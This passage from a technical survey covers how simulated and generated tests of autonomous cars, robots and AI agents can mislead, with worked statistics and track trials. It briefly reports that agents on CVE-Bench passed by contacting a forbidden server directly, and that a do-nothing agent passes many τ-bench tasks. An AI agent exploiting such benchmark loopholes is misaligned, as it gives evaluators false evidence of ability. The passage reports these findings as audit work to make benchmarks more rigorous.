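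These results come from one network and one task. Outside the experiment, the images would still lack labels, so the substitutes help engineers decide which images to label, but someone still has to label them. Attaoui and Pastore recommend that engineers group the images by similar scenes and work out the right answer for a few in each group, or label all of them by hand before retraining.

Robots that follow written instructions pose a similar problem, because checking their behavior directly would require a separate oracle for each instruction. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, 2026) applied five metamorphic relations to tests of five models, two simulated robots and four tasks. Each relation changes the robot's input and checks the effect on its path. The relations exposed several kinds of failure besides unfinished tasks, and they don't need to be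 rewritten for a new task. As with the mirrored pictures, though, a robot that makes the same mistake before and after the change can still satisfy them.

### Labels that ask too much or no longer fit

A label can be correct even when a detector can't reasonably be expected to find the object, as with the car that shows only three pixels of its bumper. Whether the tester counts such cases can change the result a lot. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, 100 are almost completely hidden, and the detector misses all of these and 30 of the other 900. Its miss rate is 13% if everyone counts, but 3.3% if the hidden pedestrians are left out. Leaving them out seems fair when testing a detector on single images, but it is riskier when testing a whole car, because a nearly hidden pedestrian may be about to step into the road.

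Labels can also stop matching the image when researchers pass simulated images through a generative network to make them more realistic. In most of their experiments, Attaoui and Pastore used a network that draws a realistic image directly from the simulator's label map. Without a label map, they had to use CycleGAN, which starts from the simulator's image instead. They warn that CycleGAN may leave out a small rock that was in the simulated scene. The label would still include the rock, so a vision network that correctly reported sand would be marked wrong. For this reason, they did not use MarsSim's labels to measure how hard CycleGAN's images were.

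The problem can be severe when a generator has no underlying scene and only alters existing images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines five programs that create images to make a classifier fail. These programs generally start from an image with a known label, change it, and assume that the label still applies. In the study, an image is *valid* if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels, so a photograph of a car is not a valid test of a program that tells animals apart. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to judge the images, two per image.

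The worst results were for photographs of house numbers. All the images were supposed to show a 5, and the classifier had labelled each one as some other digit. Among the images that both people considered valid, an average of only 38% still showed a 5. For one generator, Sinvad, 90% of the images were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. People read one of its altered 5s as a 1, so the test would have recorded a failure for a classifier that correctly answered "1".

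Results were better on other tasks. With handwritten digits, three of the programs kept the label in 92% to 99% of valid images, while the two that used generative models kept it in 54% and 58%. With larger photographs of everyday objects, the range was 83% to 100%, but this part of the study used only 20 images per program.

Human judgement was also an uncertain standard here. The two people agreed on whether an image was valid for only 68% to 76% of each program's house numbers, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the rest. Automatic checks take less work, but the two that the researchers tried matched the human judgements about 78% of the time. They rejected nearly all of one program's black-and-white house numbers, although people found 61% of them valid. They also accepted all of Sinvad's pictures of everyday objects, although people found only 60% of those valid.

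A simulator that draws each picture from its stored scene avoids the altered-digit problem, unless another program then edits the picture.

### Errors in generated answers and checks

Language-model tasks often have no single correct answer to store, so a generator may instead produce a program that scores the agent's response. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this method to train agents that search the web and report what they find. A language model gathered information online, arranged the requirements for a good answer in a tree called a rubric, and turned the rubric into a question. Another model then wrote a Python script to check answers against the rubric.

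Four graduate students examined the scripts for 50 tasks. Two scripts did not run properly, and six contained errors in applying the rubric. Some scripts added requirements the task never mentioned. Others checked only the wording of an answer and not whether it was true, or failed to mark an answer down for citing no sources. Six out of 50 is 12%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be about 6% to 24%. The students compared each script with its rubric, so this check would not have caught errors in the rubric itself.

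A later audit of 100 tasks from the final training data found fewer errors. Three scripts failed to match their rubric or task, and one rubric was faulty. Each task could take more than an hour to inspect. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to filtering. They kept a task only if another AI agent had produced an answer that scored full marks on its script. This removes many broken scripts, because no answer can satisfy an impossible requirement, but it also removes tasks that are too hard for that agent. The researchers set aside 864 such tasks for a later stage of training, and the audit did not cover them. A test set built the same way would need hard tasks, so its error rate may be higher.

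Xie and colleagues also compared 110 of the scripts' scores with people's judgements, and 108 matched. In the other two, the script scored a wrong answer as correct. So a script that contains an error can still score most answers correctly, as long as few answers trigger the error.

Other faults affect a large share of a benchmark at once. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular sets of tests for AI agents. In seven of the ten, a positive result did not reliably show that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had tasks that an agent could pass without having the ability being tested, or could not pass even if it had that ability.

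One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged, so the test checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also passes this check. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The stored answer was correct in all of these tasks, but an unchanged database does not prove that the agent understood the rules.

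Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied partly on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks largely for their popularity and included hand-written tests as well as simulated environments, so the audit does not give an error rate for generated tests in general.

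In defence of generated answers, human-checked sets such as KITTI's pedestrian labels contain errors too. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that incorrect repairs by AI agents passed the tests for 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That rate is not directly comparable with QUEST's because the types of error and task differ.

However, an error in a generator tends to repeat. A human annotator may misplace a few boxes, but one faulty line in a labelling program can misplace every box of a certain kind and push all the scores in the same direction. The program's error is also easier to repair, since correcting that line corrects every label it produced.

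Some of these errors are easy to find. A tester can run an agent that does nothing, which should fail, and a scripted solution known to be right, which should pass. Trial runs of this sort exposed a fault in CVE-Bench, a test in which agents attack websites. One attack involved making a website contact a forbidden server, and the agents succeeded suspiciously often because they could contact the server directly, without attacking the website. After Zhu and colleagues blocked that route, the agents' success rate fell by 10 percentage points.

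## What simulated results can prove about real behaviour

Even if every label and verdict in a simulated test is correct, the failure rate can differ from the real one for two reasons. The simulator may present situations in the wrong proportions, or the system may behave differently in a simulated situation than in the matching real one. Testers can often correct the failure rate for the wrong proportions with arithmetic, but they need real trials to find out whether the system behaves differently.

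### Wrong situations and wrong responses

Suppose a driving simulator spends 90% of its runs on dry roads and 10% on wet ones. The car fails in 1% of the dry runs and 5% of the wet runs, so its simulated failure rate is 1.4%. In reality, 40% of the driving is on wet roads, and the car fails in 1% of dry situations and 12% of wet ones, so its real failure rate is 5.4%.

Applying the simulated failure rates to the real mix of roads gives 2.6%. The wrong mix therefore accounts for 1.2 points of the error, and the wrong response on wet roads for the other 2.8. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula. If S(x) and R(x) are the simulated and real failure rates in situation x, then:

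real rate − simulated rate = (average of S over real situations − average of S over simulated situations) + average of (R − S) over real situations

The formula is exact. Singh and colleagues use it for models moved to a new setting, such as a second hospital, but it applies equally to models moved from a simulator to a real road. Researchers have also measured this kind of split for forecasts of a chatbot's behaviour.

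Going from 1.4% to 2.6% is a simple case of reweighting, which requires knowing the real mix of situations. Engineers typically take this mix from real-world data or expert knowledge, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). The simulator also has to cover the real situations. If 2% of real driving is on snow and the simulator has no snow, reweighting can't supply the failure rate on snow, so the overall rate is uncertain by up to 2 percentage points. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly notes that responses can be compared only for situations that both datasets contain.

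Reweighting cannot fix the wrong response, because testers cannot tell from the simulated runs that the real failure rate on wet roads is 12% rather than 5%. Whether an error counts as a wrong response or a wrong mix depends on how finely testers describe a situation. If real wet roads have deeper water than simulated ones, and testers record only "wet", the difference counts as a wrong response. If they also record the depth, part of the difference becomes a wrong mix, which they can correct by reweighting.

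The two errors can also cancel out. A simulator with too many wet roads and too much grip might produce the right overall rate by luck, and then give testers the wrong rate for a rainier city.

An unrealistic mix of scenarios is sometimes useful for finding faults rather than estimating a failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares tests drawn in proportion to real driving with tests spread over different kinds of scenario, assuming that engineers completely fix any fault they find. Neither approach is always better. Suppose testers have 1,000 runs and 100 kinds of scenario, and the car has a single fault that affects one kind. If that kind makes up 0.1% of driving and the fault causes failure in half of its cases, proportional tests have a 61% chance of missing the fault, while ten tests of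 each kind have a 0.1% chance. If that kind makes up 20% of driving and the fault causes failure in 1% of its cases, the chances of missing it are 14% with proportional tests and 90% with ten tests of each kind.

### A limit on the real failure rate

To guarantee a limit on the real failure rate from simulated runs alone, testers have to assume something about how far the simulator is from reality. One common measure is the *total variation distance*. Any set of possible runs, such as all those in which a car brakes late, has a probability in the simulator and a probability in reality, and the total variation distance is the largest difference between the two across all sets. The runs in which the system fails are one such set, so the real and simulated failure rates can differ by at most this distance.

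Suppose a simulated car stops with plenty of room in 90% of runs, stops within a metre of the pedestrian in 9%, and hits the pedestrian in 1%. The real figures are 85%, 12% and 3%. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (5 + 3 + 2)/2 = 5 points. The failure rates differ by 2 points, which is within the 5-point limit.

Suppose a system completes 10,000 simulated runs without failing. If its simulated failure rate were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)^10,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.03%. Testers can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is at most about 0.03%. If the total variation distance between simulated and real runs is 0.02, the real failure rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher.

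| Simulated runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the simulated failure rate | Upper limit on the real rate if the distance is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.0003% |

After the first few thousand runs, more simulation hardly lowers the upper limit on the real rate. To show that the real rate is below 0.1%, testers would need a simulator whose distance from reality is less than 0.001, no matter how many runs they did.

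Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove a limit of this form that also allows for failures among the runs. For pass or fail results, they assume only that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by no more than a chosen amount, α, which is a weaker assumption than a small total variation distance. They tested the limit on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting position varied, and it held with the promised confidence whenever the resulting difference stayed within α. However, the experiment compared one simulation with another, and the researchers concede that choosing α for a real system "may be challenging".

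They also warn that if a developer tests 20 controllers and reports the one with the lowest limit, that limit may be low by luck. In the worst case, 95% confidence in each limit leaves only 36% confidence in the chosen one (0.95^20). Restoring 95% confidence would raise the limit in the 10,000-run example from 0.03% to about 0.06%.

#### Measuring the distance

The guarantee depends on the figure used for the distance between simulation and reality, which testers rarely know. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, leave the user to specify this distance because the real distribution of runs is usually unknown. When the distance is measured by total variation, their method can give no guarantee unless the allowed probability of error is greater than the distance.

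One way to estimate the distance is to train a classifier to tell real runs from simulated ones. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal mixture of the two, the distance must be at least 0.2 (twice the accuracy, minus one). *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops this idea into a statistical method. However, the method gives only a lower bound, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Even if the classifier cannot tell the runs apart, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

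Estimating the distance directly takes a lot of data when there are many possible outcomes. Jiao, Han and Weissman found in *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (2017) that the best possible estimator with n samples does about as well as the obvious one with n ln n. With 1,000 real runs, that is like having about 6,900, which helps but is still far fewer than the number of ways a drive through a city can unfold.

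Long runs make the problem worse because small errors build up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, calculate the minimum overlap between simulated and real states after a given number of steps. If the distance is at most 0.001 at each step, the overlap after t steps is at least 0.999^t. For a one-minute drive simulated ten times a second, the minimum is 0.999^600, or about 55%, so the distance could grow to 0.45. It may be much smaller in practice, because a car that corrects its steering can also correct a small simulation error, but the bound alone cannot show this.

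Testers can reduce the distance between simulation and reality by comparing less detailed records, such as scores calculated from runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the fact that the distance between these scores is never greater than the distance between the runs. In one example, the estimated distance between scores was 0.142, and the target was a guarantee of being right 80% of the time. A distance that large would have ruled out a 90% guarantee. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports an estimate of 0.129 in another example.

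In the extreme case, testers could compare only the verdicts. The distance then equals the difference between the real and simulated failure rates, so measuring it requires the real failure rate, which is what the testers wanted to find out.

Other measures of the gap have similar difficulties. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) defines the gap as the largest difference between the real and predicted states over every starting state and input, and calls finding it "(likely) impossible". It instead uses the largest difference in a random sample, which may be smaller than the true maximum but never larger. When Fremont and colleagues compared their track tests with simulations of the same runs, the worst deviations were roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds. They concluded that the simulator was too inaccurate to be the only basis for guarantees about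 the real car, even though the runs looked similar.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator for each state and input, with a stated level of confidence. The method uses samples from the simulator, which can produce many in parallel. Applying it to the gap between a simulator and a physical machine would require samples from the machine.

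### How much one verdict reveals

Engineers often have to decide whether a particular simulated failure is worth investigating. That depends on how common real failures are as well as on the simulator's accuracy.

Suppose the real system would fail in 1% of situations. The simulator reproduces 80% of these failures, but it also shows failures in 5% of the situations that the real system would pass. In 10,000 situations, there are 100 real failures, of which 80 also fail in simulation and 20 pass. Of the other 9,900 situations, 495 fail in simulation and 9,405 pass. Only 80 of the 575 simulated failures, about 14%, would be failures in reality. Of the 9,425 simulated passes, 20, about 0.2%, would be failures in reality.

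A simulated pass reduces the chance of a real failure from 1% to 0.2%, and a simulated failure raises it from 1% to 14%. A 14% chance may well justify a track test, but it doesn't show that the car has a defect. The simulated failure rate of 5.75% is nearly six times the real rate of 1%.

The same simulator gives different predictive values in harder situations. If engineers choose situations in which the real system would fail 20% of the time, 80% of simulated failures are real, but the real system would fail in 5% of simulated passes. Testers who measure how often simulated failures are real in difficult scenarios should not expect the same figure in ordinary traffic.

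Testers also have to use real trials to measure the simulator's accuracy. With a real failure rate of 1%, 1,000 randomly chosen trials would produce about ten failures. If the simulator reproduced eight of them, its true rate of catching failures could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### Comparing simulated and real failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator estimates risk accurately enough. They first split the difference between the measured simulated and real failure rates into three parts. Two are sampling errors, one from the limited number of simulated runs and one from the limited number of real runs. The third is the simulator's bias, the difference between the rates that unlimited simulated and real runs would produce. More simulated runs reduce only the simulated sampling error.

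They then define *Risk Estimation Fidelity*. A simulator meets this standard if its estimated failure rate is within a tolerance ε of the estimate from real data, with confidence of at least 1 − α. In a hypothetical example, they set the tolerance at 2 percentage points and the confidence at 95%. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Allowing for sampling error, they calculate an 83% chance that the difference is within 2 points, so the simulator does not qualify.

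Next, the engineers in the example double the simulated runs to 4,000 and get 102 near misses. The chance rises to 91%, which is still too low. Even unlimited simulated runs at this near-miss rate would raise it to only about 92%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios. The engineers then improve the simulator, which now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and barely qualifies.

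Finally, the engineers run 50,000 scenarios on the approved simulator and estimate its near-miss rate at 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies to the simulator, not the real car. The simulator was approved with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, while the 500 real scenarios alone gave the real rate to within about 1.6 points. The 50,000 runs therefore add little to what the engineers knew about this car's overall near-miss rate. They could be more useful for comparing new versions of the software, provided the simulator's bias stays about the same across versions.

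Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The simulated and real failure rates can match even if the failures occur in completely different situations. When failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also shows none may qualify without any test of whether it can reproduce a failure. The definition also penalises false confidence no more heavily than false alarms. The researchers therefore regard a failed comparison as good evidence of a problem with the simulator or the real sample, but they think a successful one needs support from other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models.

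### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Testers don't have to assume anything about the simulator's accuracy if they can measure its average error. The real success rate equals the simulated success rate plus the average difference between real and simulated results. Testers can easily run thousands of simulations to estimate the simulated rate. They can estimate the average difference from a small number of *paired trials*, in which the system faces the same situation once in reality and once in simulation.

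Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of a large number of simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 28 times in simulation and 25 times in reality. Its success rate in these trials is 3/50, or 6 percentage points, lower in reality, so the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 54%.

This is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The basic calculation is older than the name, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is equivalent to the difference estimator from survey statistics. The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired trials are a random sample of the situations that matter and the extra simulated runs come from the same mix of situations.

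A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the estimate's variance as Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n, where Y is the real result, f the simulated one, n the number of paired real and simulated trials, and N the number of extra simulated runs. Enough extra simulated runs bring the first term close to zero, but only more paired trials or a better simulator can reduce the second.

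Suppose the robot succeeds half the time in both reality and simulation, and testers can run only 50 real trials. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, each result has a variance of 0.25. Without simulation, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points, on either side of the estimate.

Now suppose the real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.8, which here means they agree in 90% of the paired trials. The variance of their difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. The interval extends 1.96 × √(0.1/50), or about 9 points, on either side. Testers would need 125 real trials to get an interval this narrow without the simulator.

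At a correlation of 0.5, where the simulated and real results agree in 75% of trials, the variance of the difference is 0.25. This equals the variance of the real results alone, so the simulator brings no benefit. At lower correlations, it makes the estimate less precise. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about 16 points on either side.

#### Giving the simulator less weight

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this harm by multiplying the simulated results by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves them out. With the best weight and many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be from the real results alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. In the example, the interval is ±8 points at a correlation of 0.8 and ±12 points at 0.5.

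Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: a simulator reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is its correlation with reality. A correlation of 0.8 therefore saves 64% of the trials, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. By their formulas, the simulator that reproduced 80% of real failures with 5% false alarms has a correlation of only about 0.32 when 1% of situations fail, so it would save about 10% of the real trials.

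Testers have to estimate the best weight from the same few real trials. Mani and colleagues show that the weighted method can therefore do worse than real trials alone. For normally distributed results, it does better only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 trials and 0.24 with 20. Using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the trials in half avoids this but raises the required correlation to about 0.21 with 50 trials.

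#### Experiments with a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the unweighted correction on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also drew more than 2,100 other objects from an existing library for the extra simulated runs. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

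The researchers tested two control programs, or *policies*. One had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and a confidence level of 90%.

| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
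| Average simulated score in paired trials | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real-minus-simulated difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated runs narrowed the full width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances in the table suggest that the correction could have saved nearly half of the real trials. The actual saving was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used a cautious interval that is valid for small samples and does not require normally distributed results.

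The simulator added nothing to the real trials of π0 in the easier positions, although its average score was only 5 points too low. The real robot almost always succeeded, so its scores varied little, and the simulator did not predict which attempts would go wrong. A simulator that is always 30 points too low could be more useful, because its error would be easy to correct.

The same robot in the same starting position can succeed once and fail the next time, so a single simulated run is a poor predictor of a single real one. The researchers therefore ran 20 simulations from slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaged the scores, but the correlations were still only moderate. They also cite evidence that simulators can rank different policies in roughly the right order, but that does not mean a simulator can predict which attempts by one policy will succeed.

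For π0, the researchers reused objects to increase the number of simulated runs to 50,000. The interval had stopped narrowing well before that, because the 60 paired trials limited how narrow it could get.

The additional objects may also have introduced a bias. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in the paired simulations but 0.77 in the additional ones. If this gap arose because the additional objects were harder, the corrected estimate would be about 0.05 too low, because the paired trials measure the simulator's error on the original objects, not the difference between the two collections. Badithela and colleagues would have preferred to draw both sets from one large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, but no such collection existed.

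Paired trials are least useful for rare failures. If a system passes all 50 of its real trials and their simulated counterparts, the measured difference is zero in every pair, so the simple variance formula wrongly gives the correction zero uncertainty. The 50 real passes by themselves show only that the real failure rate is probably below about 6%.

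## The same test run in simulation and on a physical machine

Researchers rarely repeat simulated driving tests with a full-size car, partly because track tests are slow to stage. Fremont and colleagues did so for the hesitating pedestrian scenario, which they had written in the scenario language Scenic. They first made a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, the test facility in Concord, California, where they ran the track tests. They drove around recording laser scans and photographs, built a 3D surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road, and laid the photographs over it.

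Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, controlled both the simulated car and a real Lincoln. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone timed the delay from when the car moved off and launched the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, repeating all 1,294 simulated tests would have taken about 52 half-days of driving.

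### Twenty-three runs on a test track

The team chose seven of the simulated tests. Two had failed, because the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Three had passed, but their timings were close to those of tests that failed, so a small error in launching the dummy might turn them into failures. The last two had passed, as had all the tests with similar timings. The team left out simulated failures with long delays before the pedestrian set off, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

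| Result in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Fail | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Pass, timing close to failures | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Pass, timing close to failures | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Pass, timing close to failures | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
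| Pass, timing far from failures | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Pass, timing far from failures | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%). In one unsafe run, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 track runs of tests that had passed in simulation were safe (93.3%).

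With so few runs, both percentages are very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval is 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to 99.8% for the second. These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent when several repeat the same test.

The simulated verdicts carried some information. If they had carried none, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight would have been a little under 1%. Counting tests instead of runs gives a more cautious estimate. The two tests that failed in simulation had the highest shares of unsafe runs on the track, and with seven tests the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21.

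The number of dangerous timings that the simulator missed is much harder to estimate. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests failed. If 62.5% of those would also fail on the track, about 16 are real failures. But if one in 15 of the simulated passes would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 85 more, which is most of the real failures. This estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs came from tests that the team had picked for being close to failure. The other five runs, from tests further from failure, were all safe, but a true failure rate as high as 45% could still produce five safe runs in a row one time in 20.

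The worst mismatch came in a test where the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but only 1.94 m away in the first track run. In the next two track runs the distance was 6.36 m and 5.73 m, close to the simulated figure. A single track run could therefore have made the simulator look either badly wrong or nearly perfect.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to see what had gone wrong in the six unsafe runs. In four of them, including the 1.94 m one, Apollo seems to have kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision was the only run in which it failed to detect the dummy, which it missed for at least a second. More realistic images might have helped the simulator reproduce the collision, but would probably have made less difference to the other five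 runs.

Some of the mismatch came from launching the dummy by hand, which nobody can time exactly. To remove this error, the team measured the dummy's actual timings in four of the track runs and ran five simulations with each run's timings. The simulated and real cars' paths still differed by the equivalent of 0.9 to 1.4 m on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4 m. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the effect of driving slightly uphill.

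### A model car and its digital copy

A small car makes it practical to run hundreds of paired tests, each with one simulated and one physical run. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car with its own simulator. Their track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide, with four curves and no other traffic. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the physical camera's.

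The tests used three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which steer using camera images. The researchers trained each network twice, once on 30 laps that a person had driven in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the physical track. Because the two versions learned from different images, some of the differences between the simulated and physical results may come from the training rather than the simulator. But each version could drive well in the environment it was trained in, where all six completed 50 laps without leaving the road.

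The comparison covered the steering angle, the car's distance from the middle of the road, and the network's uncertainty, which was measured by the same method as in the Mars experiment.

The simulator records the car's position, but in the physical tests the position has to be estimated. The researchers trained another network to do this, using simulated images that CycleGAN had made more realistic, with the simulator's positions as labels. On 6,638 real images that they labelled by hand, the network's average error was about 2.3 cm, or 4% of the road's width. They placed the car by hand for these images, so the check does not cover errors that arise only when the car is moving.

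The steering angles in simulation and reality did not differ significantly for any of the three networks, but the cars' positions did. The physical car followed a less smooth line, with sharper turns and more corrections, and its networks were more uncertain. Stocco and colleagues suggest that changing light and camera noise made the real images harder to interpret, and that the physical wheels took time to respond to a command. Two cars can receive much the same mix of left and right commands over a lap and still follow different lines, because the timing also matters. From the steering angles alone, the researchers would have concluded that the simulator matched reality well.

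#### Damaged images

The researchers then tried to make the cars fail by using software to alter the camera images during driving. They ran 642 laps, half in simulation and half on the physical track. In 570 laps, the software applied one of 19 *corruptions*, such as blur or artificial fog, at one of five strengths. In the other 72, it added an *adversarial* pattern, which the researchers had computed from the network's training images to push the car off course.

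| Change to the images | Simulated laps without leaving the road | Physical laps without leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour saturation | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Lower image quality | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Adversarial pattern | 4 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruptions cause more failures, and worse ones, in reality than in simulation. The difference in number was small, as the simulated cars left the road in 197 of the 285 corrupted laps and the physical cars in 206. The difference in severity was larger, as the simulated cars left the road and did not return in 152 laps and the physical cars in 191.

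Blur and changes in brightness or contrast impaired the physical cars more than the simulated ones, but noise, artificial weather and lower image quality impaired them slightly less. Stocco and colleagues think the simulator leaves out details that matter for exposing failures. Uneven light and slow steering may have already reduced the physical car's margin for error, so that a blurred curve was enough to send it off the road.

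The simulated cars did worse than the physical ones against adversarial patterns, which rely on small, precise changes to pixel values. Simulated images are clean and predictable, so the pattern has its intended effect in frame after frame. Real images vary more, and their noise can partly weaken that effect. The difference depended heavily on the network. Chauffeur completed all 12 physical laps but only four of 12 in simulation, while DAVE-2 failed all 24 of its laps.

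No adversarial pattern did more harm on the physical car than in simulation, so Stocco and colleagues suggest that testers can run such attacks in simulation alone. Doing so would have missed no failures on this car, but 10 of the 32 simulated failures would have been false alarms. The patterns were also purely digital, so the experiment did not test a misleading sticker on the road, which the camera would capture from changing angles and distances.

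#### Passes that did not hold

The physical car failed 25 (29%) of 86 corruption tests that the simulated car had passed, and in 21 of those 25 it left the road without recovering. False alarms, meaning tests failed only in simulation, were rarer. The physical car passed 79 corruption tests in all, including 61 of the 86, so about 18 of its passes must have been failures in simulation, or about 9% of the simulated failures.

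A simulated failure therefore predicted the physical result much more reliably than a simulated pass did. But these predictive values come from a very harsh test, in which the physical car failed 72% of the time, and they would not apply to ordinary laps.

The network's uncertainty in simulation helped to identify the passes that would become failures on the physical car. If testers had repeated only the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty on the physical car, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for 42 passes chosen at random. In all four missed failures, the car left the road for good. Stocco and colleagues put the missed failures at 5%, which is their share of all 86 tests, but these four are 16% of the failures. The researchers also tried the car's position as a guide, without success, so the result for uncertainty needs confirming on new runs.

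A model car at walking pace also leaves out much of what makes full-size cars dangerous. In the earlier braking test, reducing the braking rate from 6 to 4.5 m/s² added 6.25 m to the braking distance at 15 m/s. At the Donkey Car's top speed of 1.4 m/s, the same error would add about 5 cm. An experiment with this car can show a good deal about how networks perform on real camera images, but very little about tyres, brakes or pedestrians.

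### Comparing faults instead of runs

Engineers often care more about whether simulation reveals the fault behind a failure than about whether it reproduces a particular failed run. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) examined this for Oz, a weeding robot that drives between rows of vegetables and is sold by the French company Naïo Technologies. While Naïo tested a new version of the software in real fields, researchers at LAAS, a French laboratory, tested the same version in simulation without knowing what the field tests had found.

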